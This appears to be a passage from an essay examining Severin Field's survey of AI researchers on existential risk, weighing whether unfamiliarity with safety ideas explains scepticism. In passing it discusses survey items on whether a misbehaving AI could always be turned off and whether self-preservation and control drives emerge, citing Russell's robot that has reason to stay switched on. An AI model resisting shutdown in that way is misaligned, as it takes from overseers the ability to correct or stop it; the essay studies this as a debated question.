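Some experts may misread the case for concern because they have never studied it. Severin Field investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which had 111 participants. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about a tenth replied. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship where he did the work. Two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

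Field misstates his best-known figure in the abstract, where he writes that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. His detailed results show that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The remaining 16% must have known a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. Even so, most of the experts probably couldn't have explained the idea that LeCun and Russell argued about.

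Participants who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Field asked how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

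*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts this more strongly, citing Field as having shown that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" how much they have encountered safety ideas. His survey can't establish that, because it measured knowledge and opinion at the same time. Scepticism may instead be why some experts don't know the vocabulary, since a researcher who thinks superintelligence is remote has little reason to read about controlling it. In Field's sample, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

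The safety researchers in the sample complicate the comparison further, because they both know the terms and chose their jobs partly out of concern about AI. About 25 people knew scalable oversight, and about 4 of them thought an AI could always be turned off. If all ten or so safety researchers were in that group and none of them thought this, the figure without them would be 4 out of 15, or about 27%, which is much closer to the 41% among everyone else. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly linked to rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

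People can also know the worry behind a term without knowing the term. Just over half of the participants agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI, more than twice as many as knew instrumental convergence well. But Field's wording makes this result hard to interpret. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on but no drive to survive, so someone who accepted his argument could disagree with the statement.

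Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated the two explanations. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages, including one by Russell on alignment and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and very different passages produced similar reactions. If sceptics mainly lacked exposure, one might expect Russell's passage to have raised concern more than the others. But the reading took less than five minutes, and because only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

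Unfamiliarity with the arguments for concern does little to explain the views of the best-known sceptics. LeCun understood Russell's argument in 2019, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had studied the case for concern at length. Melanie Mitchell is a partial exception, since she had missed the subtler version of Russell's argument even after debating him. Unfamiliarity could explain more about the views of the thousands of researchers who have never debated the subject.

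The safety researchers in Field's sample were themselves less familiar than the others with some technical ideas in machine learning, such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how uncertain quantities depend on one another. A sceptic could therefore use the same kind of evidence to argue that people worry about AI because they know less about how it works, and Field's survey could not rule that out either.
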